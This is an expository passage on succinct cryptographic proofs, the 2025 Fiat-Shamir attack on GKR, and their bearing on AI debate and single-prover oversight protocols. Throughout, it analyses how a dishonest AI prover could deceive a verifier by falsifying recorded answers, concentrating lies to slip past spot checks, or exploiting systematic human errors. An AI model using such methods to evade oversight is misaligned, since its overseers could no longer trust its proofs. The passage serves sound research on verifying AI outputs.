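If the encoded proof has 2^30 bits, or about 134 megabytes, each opened bit comes with 30 hashes of 32 bytes. The 120 openings add up to about 115 kilobytes. An honest Alice already has the string and the tree, so she only has to look up the answers.

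### Why a cheat can't use the false proofs

Now suppose the claim is false. Alice sends some root, and the judge asks for a certain bit. The 30 hashes that accompany her answer contain 7,680 bits, while a root has only 256, so on average 2^7,424 sets of hashes lead from the answer 0 to any given root, and the same number lead from the answer 1. So for practically any root and any checks, openings exist that would convince the judge, as long as some combination of answers passes the checks.

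To use them, Alice would have to be able to open the same bit as both 0 and 1. If she could, the two paths would start from different values at the bottom of the tree and end at the same root, so two different inputs must produce the same hash somewhere on the way up. Comparing the paths level by level would reveal that collision.

She doesn't show both openings in a single conversation, so the security proof runs her many times. Chiesa, Dall’Agnol and colleagues (2024), in *Untangling the Security of Kilian’s Protocol*, describe the procedure. Save a copy of Alice just after she sends the root. Give the copy fresh coin tosses, record the bits it opens, restore it, and repeat. This gradually fills in a string. If Alice keeps convincing the judge, there are three possible explanations for any one success:

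- The recorded string would have passed the same checks. For a false claim this has probability at most p, the error of the PCP.
- She opened a bit that no earlier run had opened. With ℓ/ε runs on a string of length ℓ, this has probability at most ε.
- She opened a bit differently from before, which gives a collision.

Her chance of fooling the judge is therefore at most p + c + ε, where c is the chance of finding two conflicting openings with roughly ℓ/ε times Alice's computation. For the string of 2^30 bits and ε = 1%, ℓ/ε is about 107 billion. If Alice could fool the judge half the time with a billion hash calculations per run, one could find a collision with about 10^20 calculations, far fewer than the roughly 3 × 10^38 that the best general method needs.

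The procedure resembles cross-examination, except that the saved copies are part of the game in debate, while in Kilian's protocol they appear only in the proof that the judge is safe.

However, this proof has to rerun Alice, which weakens its bound. Against an Alice who can do 2^60 steps of work, the bound in Chiesa and colleagues' paper adds about one in 42 million to p, ignoring constants. If one treats the hash function as perfectly random, the extra term falls to about one in 10^41. Chiesa and colleagues show that significantly better bounds would also improve the analysis of Schnorr's protocol, a much-studied identification scheme, beyond what anyone has achieved.

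### Removing the conversation

Kilian's protocol convinces only the judge who tossed the coins. Anyone else might suspect that Alice knew the checks in advance. Micali removed the interaction with a method that Fiat and Shamir had proposed in 1986. Alice hashes the root of her tree and uses the output in place of the judge's coin tosses. She can then publish the proof, and anyone can recompute the hash and check the proof.

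A dishonest Alice can now test her attempts privately before submitting one. In the live protocol she gets one attempt, with a one in 1.1 trillion chance of success. Here she can change one bit of her string, update the tree, and see whether she would pass the new checks, repeating this until she does. At a million attempts per second, she would need about 13 days on average. Increasing the number of checks from 40 to 128 raises the expected number of attempts to 2^128.

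The security proof for the Fiat-Shamir method uses the random oracle model, which treats the hash function as a truly random function that everyone can consult. Real hash functions are short public programs. Guan and Yogev (2025) note in *Micali’s SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir* that for some choices of the commitment scheme (here, the hash tree), Micali's construction fails no matter which hash function produces the checks. They also give a version that is secure without the random oracle under strong assumptions, so no attack can work against every choice of components.

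### The 2025 attack

In the early 2000s, cryptographers designed interactive protocols that were secure until the Fiat-Shamir method made them non-interactive. Practitioners mostly ignored these examples because nobody would build such a protocol. Then Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Soukhanov attacked a type of system that companies had deployed, as Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) recounts.

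*Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Arnon and Yogev, 2025) explains the idea with a toy protocol. Alice claims that a program gives a certain output on a secret input she knows. She commits to the program and the input, the judge sends a random string, and she reveals both. The judge accepts if the program gives the claimed output or, as a deliberate weakness, if it outputs the random string. This weakness is harmless in a live conversation because Alice has to commit before she sees the string.

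The Fiat-Shamir method replaces the string with a hash of her commitments, so she can write a program that computes and outputs it. The program can't easily contain a hash of itself, so she supplies that hash as the secret input. The judge then accepts a false claim without her having to find a collision.

The real attack targeted a protocol called GKR, which has no deliberate weakness and checks the run of a program at random points. Given its own hash as input, the malicious program computes which points the judge will check and sets its internal values to look right there. Alice can hide it inside a program that does a legitimate job. Quanta Magazine gives the example of a program that grades every homework assignment correctly but lets her "prove" that wrong answers received full marks.

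The attack works for every hash function, but only if the proof system accepts programs complex enough to compute the hash that sets the checks, and Alice can get people to accept a program she has tampered with.

Experts disagree about how easily an attacker could meet the second condition. Justin Thaler told Quanta Magazine that people were unlikely to choose such programs because others would be more efficient. In the near term, he worried more about ordinary bugs. Canetti thought an attacker could slip the malicious part into complex code during routine changes, and Yogev thought criminals could use the attack to steal money. Schneier called the situations "highly contrived" in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* and didn't expect practical attacks.

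*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) makes the problem look broader than Schneier suggested. It extends the attack to systems in which a program generates the statement to be proved, including variants of the well-known systems Spartan and Aurora. The attack works whenever a cheat can prepare a convincing transcript before the protocol fixes the statement.

The company Polyhedra, whose product used the vulnerable design, quickly patched it with a change the attackers had suggested. The attackers proposed allowing only programs too simple to calculate the hash. Arnon and Yogev consider this impractical, because real hash functions are simple and the programs people want to check are large. They instead require Alice to solve a puzzle before she learns the checks. The puzzle takes more work than the program can do, but the judge can check the solution quickly. Their proof covers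 only three-message protocols and a model of the known attacks, so a new kind of attack might still succeed. Fenzi's remedy derives the first check from the generated statement instead of the program, and the paper proves that this restores security against the extended attack.

The Fiat-Shamir method is still widely used. In *Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, a draft specification for internet protocols, Orrù (2026) still states the method's security in the random oracle model and warns that implementers often get it wrong.

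### Who faces the hard search

In both Kilian's protocol and an obfuscated argument, something exists that nobody can feasibly find. The difference is who needs it.

| | Kilian's protocol | Factoring debate |
|---|---|---|
| What is hard to find | A collision | A factor of N |
| Who needs to find it | A dishonest Alice | An honest Bob |
| Result if nobody can | The judge rejects her false claim | Alice wins with her false claim |
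| Result if P equals NP | Alice can cheat | Bob can catch her |
| Who chooses the instance | The judge | Alice |

A definition therefore has to specify who must solve the hard problem, not just that the debate contains one, and the designers can sometimes change who that is. For example, every prime number has a short certificate of primality that a judge can check in polynomial time. If the rules required Alice to present one, she would lose the debate about RSA-2048, because no certificate exists for a composite number. This remedy works only for claims with short proofs, that is, claims in NP.

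A definition also has to specify where the instances come from. Definitions for hash functions use a random key, and a definition for debate would need a distribution over questions and over the ways Alice splits them. For a single question, Rogaway's approach needs no distribution. For example, running a winning Bob against Alice in the naive factoring debate about RSA-2048 is an explicit procedure for factoring that number.

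Third, a formal statement must specify the amount of computation, because "neither debater can find the flaw" is vague without a running time and a success rate. In the factoring debate, a Bob who wins half the time can be used to find a factor half the time, in the time it takes to run one debate. In Kilian's protocol, turning an attack into a collision can take billions of runs, so the guarantee is weaker.

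The two cases differ in whether the judge can set the difficulty. Kilian's judge can, by picking the hash function and making its output longer. Going from 256 to 512 bits raises the number of attempts needed to find a collision from about 2^128 to about 2^256, while honest users do only a little more work. Cryptographers call such a setting a security parameter.

In a debate, Alice has something close to such a setting, and the judge does not. If the developers double Bob's budget for checking leaves, she can cancel the increase by adding one more level to the argument built from unrelated statements. She can also switch to a different kind of problem. A cryptographer needs only one family of hard problems that has survived years of attack, but a debate designer must consider every hard problem that Alice could work into a plausible argument.

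The 2025 attack shows that cryptographic systems also become vulnerable when a cheater can choose what the judge checks. Fenzi could repair them by fixing the statement before the checks begin. In a recursive debate, fixing the whole argument in advance would require writing it out, which recursion is meant to avoid.

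## Succinct proofs when the steps rest on human judgement

Kilian's protocol needs only one prover, and nobody has to train an honest Bob or find the flaw in a false proof. Developers could therefore drop the second debater and have a single AI system prove its answers cryptographically, provided a computer can carry out every step of the computation. But cryptographers have proved that no protocol of this kind works for every computation in which some steps require a person to answer a question.

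### Why the proofs need to see inside each step

A result relativizes if it still holds when everyone involved can consult the same black box, such as the judgement oracle, whatever answers the box gives.

The proof that a lone prover can reach PSPACE relies on arithmetisation, as Feige and Kilian's refereed games do. Arithmetisation represents true as 1 and false as 0. "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These expressions give the right results for 0s and 1s, but they can also be evaluated at other numbers. For example, "x or y" is −7 at x = 3 and y = 5. Evaluating the formula at such numbers helps the judge catch lies. If the prover lies about the formula, she has to defend the wrong polynomial, and two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points. The judge picks numbers at random and, at the end, works out the formula's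 value at those numbers.

Suppose the formula includes a lawyer's answer to whether a given clause of the contract matches the agreed terms. The formula represents each clause by its number in binary, so clause 212 is 11010100, and the lawyer can answer for that clause. But the judge's last step might need the lawyer's answer for a clause whose first binary digit is 3 and whose second is 5, and no such clause exists. If an ordinary program gave the answers instead, the judge could work out a value from its code, but nobody has the code for a lawyer's judgement.

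The game between two debaters never requires such a value, because Alice and Bob choose only 0s and 1s. The debate theorem therefore still holds with the oracle.

No other single-prover proof can avoid the problem in general, because with a randomly chosen oracle, IP and PSPACE differ with probability 1. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) cites this 1994 result.

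In 2025 the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute held that to matter for AI safety, "an interactive proof result must relativize" (quoted in *How to Avoid Debate*). This is best read as a rule of thumb. It doesn't apply if a computer can do the final check, and some researchers already train models to prove their answers in such cases. A result that relativizes can also be of little practical use, as the original debate theorem is when Bob has limited computation.

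### A result that depends on every answer

Kilian's protocol is an argument system, so it only has to stop provers with limited computation from proving false claims. Barbara and colleagues asked whether this weaker requirement allows succinct arguments about programs that call a black box. They studied programs that query a random oracle, which gives an independent random answer to each new question and the same answer when a question is repeated.

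Some programs of t steps provably have no argument system in which the verifier, the party checking the proof, asks the oracle far fewer than t questions. This holds even if the proof is much longer than the computation, the verifier and prover exchange many messages, and the prover has limited computing power.

Suppose a program asks the oracle 1,000 yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. Reversing any single answer reverses the result. (The program in the paper computes several results of this kind.) A verifier who asks only ten of the questions can be fooled as follows:

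1. In one world the number is odd. An honest Alice proves this, and the verifier accepts.
2. In a second world, one answer chosen at random is the other way round, so the number is even.
3. In the second world, a dishonest Alice runs the honest Alice's program but feeds it the first world's answer to that one question. The program writes the same proof as before.
4. The verifier has a 1% chance of asking about the reversed answer. Otherwise it sees exactly what it saw in the first world, and accepts.

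A verifier that always accepts honest proofs would therefore accept this false one at least 99% of the time. To accept it no more than a third of the time, the verifier would have to ask about at least 667 of the 1,000 answers.

The dishonest Alice does hardly any more work than the honest one. In Kilian's protocol, a cheating prover has to find a collision, but here Alice has nothing to search for, so limiting her computing power doesn't help. More conversation doesn't help either, because she can keep pretending in every reply.

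Barbara and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the length of the proof. Suppose Alice claims that there is a 1,000-bit plan that passes 1,000 checks by the oracle. If her proof has at most 100 bits, there are about 2^101 possible proofs. A verifier who asks the oracle a million questions after reading a proof would look at only about 2^121 answers across all possible proofs. Since there are 2^1,000 possible plans, the verifier would almost never look at the answers that decide whether a particular plan passes. Alice therefore can't compress her evidence to much less than the length of the plan, even if the verifier asks a very large number of questions.

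With a second debater, as in doubly-efficient debate, a human can check the odd-or-even program by answering one question instead of hundreds, though Bob has to know all 1,000 answers himself.

Human judgement isn't random, and the theorem doesn't rule out succinct arguments for black boxes with more structure. Barbara and colleagues list several for which such arguments exist. One of these signs its answers, so Alice can show the signatures as evidence. A lawyer could sign answers too, but would have to give all of them first, and the proof was meant to save that effort.

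### Spot checks on a fixed record

*How to Avoid Debate*, which Chen, Kalai and Xi published in July 2026, gives single-prover protocols for two cases that the theorem does not cover. One is robust computation. A program is ε-robust if, on every input, changing at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers does not change the program's result. Questions that depend on earlier answers are recomputed after each change.

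The odd-or-even program isn't robust, and neither is a contract review that rejects the contract if any clause is bad. A program that checks whether most of 99 papers support an assumption gives the same output after nine answers change if 66 papers support it. But the program isn't robust if another possible input gives a split of 50 to 49, because the definition covers every input.

The simplest protocol for robust programs uses a hash tree:

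1. Alice runs the whole program and records every question and answer. She builds a hash tree over the record and sends the root.
2. She uses Kilian's protocol to prove that she has a record with this root, and that the program says "yes" when it uses the recorded answers.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε places in the record at random. Alice opens them, and the verifier puts those questions to the oracle.

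Step 2 works because the answers are now ordinary data, so checking the program no longer involves the black box. Step 3 tests whether most of the data is true, without anyone having to locate the particular answers that Alice altered. If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, the verifier will probably find one. If fewer are false, robustness means they can't change the result.

With ε = 1%, the verifier asks 200 questions. If more than 1% of the recorded answers are false, the chance that all 200 are true is at most 0.99^200, or about 13%. The theorem uses a looser error bound of one half. Ten runs, with 2,000 questions in total, reduce that bound to about one in a thousand.

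These numbers don't depend on the length of the program. If the program requires a person to answer a million questions at three minutes each, answering them all would take 50,000 hours, while one run of the protocol takes ten hours.

The spot checks compare Alice's answers with people's answers, which may themselves be wrong. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, discusses consistent human mistakes as a weak point of debate, and they also affect these checks. If people misjudge 3% of the questions, Alice can record their mistaken answers and pass every spot check. Robustness to 1% errors then no longer guarantees the right result.

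### Checksums instead of hashes

A prover with unlimited computing power could find collisions, so a hash tree wouldn't bind her to one record. *How to Avoid Debate* therefore also gives protocols without hashes, in which the verifier reads a few places in a long record and rejects if the record is far from every acceptable one. But only Alice has the record, and she may lie about what it contains.

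If no question depends on an earlier answer, the verifier can check everything the prover sends. The verifier asks the oracle whether the prover's answers are right, and the prover gives an ordinary interactive proof that the program asks those questions.

If later questions do depend on earlier answers, the verifier works backwards from the last batch of questions to the first. This could let Alice cheat by changing a few early answers in different ways to justify different later questions, then choosing whichever version suits the verifier's checks. The protocol prevents this by making her send a checksum of each batch at the start.

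A checksum is a summary built from an error-correcting code. Two records that each differ from the true one in at most r places can differ from each other in at most 2r. Under the code, two different records this close always have different checksums, so Alice can't switch between them. This works however much computing power she has, but the checksum is much longer than a hash. For r = 10,000, it needs about 20,000 symbols, while the root of a hash tree needs 32 bytes.

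The table lists the resources that each of the four protocols uses. The input has n bits, and the program makes ℓ queries in d batches. D is the depth of the program when written as a circuit. In the first two rows, 2^−σ is the chance of accepting a false claim. Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Version | Provers it stops | Verifier's time | Questions to the oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
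| Robust, one batch | All | Õ(σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n)) | O(σ/ε) | Õ(D) |
| Robust, several batches | All | Õ(σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n)) | Õ(σd/ε) | Õ(dD) |
| Robust, with a hash tree | Those with limited computation | Õ(1/ε + n) | O(1/ε) | O(1) |
| Low-degree oracle | Those with limited computation | Õ(n) | 1 | Õ(1) |

For ε = 1%, σ = 10 and five batches, the second row gives about 5,000 questions, ignoring the omitted factors. The verifier's time in the first two rows also grows with εℓ, which is 10,000 for a program that asks a million questions. A smaller ε reduces that term but requires more spot checks.

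### Robustness and sensitivity

Robustness is a stricter version of the condition in the October debate protocol. Li and colleagues show that an ε-robust program has a fractional block sensitivity of at most order 1/ε. If each of the ℓ answers has weight 1/(εℓ), their total weight is 1/ε. Reversing the result takes more than εℓ changes, so every sensitive block has a total weight above 1. At ε = 1%, the sensitivity is at most 100.

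A program can have low sensitivity without being robust. The earlier program about 99 papers and an honest search of the literature had a sensitivity of about 4.9, but changing the one answer about the search changes its conclusion, so it isn't even 1%-robust. Bob can check the search answer more often than the others, whereas the spot checks in *How to Avoid Debate* are equally likely to pick any answer.

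The October protocol rejects an argument that is too sensitive, whereas the single-prover protocol assumes robustness without testing it. Suppose the developers wrongly believe that a program with a million questions is 1%-robust, when 100 false answers are enough to change its result. A dishonest Alice can falsify those 100 answers, and 200 spot checks have only a 2% chance of finding one.

Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest making programs robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This guards against careless answers, but Alice can concentrate her lies on one question. If nine lawyers answer each of the contract program's 2,000 questions, she can hide a bad clause by falsifying five of the 18,000 answers. The program now tolerates four changes, or about 0.02%, so the protocol needs 9,000 spot checks, more than the 2,000 answers needed to ask each original question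 once.

### An oracle that is a polynomial

In the other case that *How to Avoid Debate* covers, the oracle's answers must be values of a low-degree polynomial over a large finite field (a number system with finitely many elements), but the program doesn't have to be robust.

Alice writes her list of questions as a polynomial G, so that G(1) is the first question, G(2) the second, and so on. She writes the answers as another polynomial, F. She commits to both and proves that the program outputs "yes" when it uses them. The verifier then picks a random point u, asks her for G(u) and F(u), and asks the oracle only the question G(u).

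If any recorded answer is false, F differs from the polynomial of correct answers, and the two agree at very few points. For a program with a million gates, an oracle of degree 1,000 and a field with 2^128 elements, the chance of picking a point where they agree is at most about 3 in 10^30. The theorem of Barbara and colleagues doesn't apply, because Alice can't change one answer of a polynomial and leave the rest unchanged.

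For human judgement, though, this brings back the problem with the clause whose binary digits were 3 and 5, because G(u) is usually not a question anyone could ask a person. A database is more promising, because a standard construction turns any database into a low-degree polynomial. But evaluating that polynomial at a random point generally means reading the whole database, so the verifier would need someone trustworthy to do this. Chen, Kalai and Xi describe the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

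### What replaces the assumptions about debaters

*How to Avoid Debate* argues for a single prover because debate makes three assumptions that may be unrealistic: that both AI systems have the right incentives, that they are equally able, and that one of them is truthful. The objection about truthfulness applies more to refereed delegation than to debate, because debate relies on training to produce an honest debater.

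The objection about equal ability is stronger, because a single-prover protocol has no Bob whom a more capable Alice could beat. The versions without hashes work against a prover of any ability, as long as the program is robust.

In exchange, the verifier needs a short description of the whole program before the proof begins. Li and colleagues consider the two approaches incomparable because their Alice can invent her decomposition as the debate goes on. The single prover also has to run the entire program, so she can't use the protocol for an argument too long to write out.

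Chen, Kalai and Xi list as an open problem the case where the verifier has no description of the computation, which would cover tasks that people don't know how to do themselves. Alice could submit a plan as part of the input, as she does in doubly-efficient debate. But the program would then have to check that every step of the plan is sound. If a plan has one bad step, changing the answer about that step could be enough to get the plan accepted, so the program wouldn't be robust.
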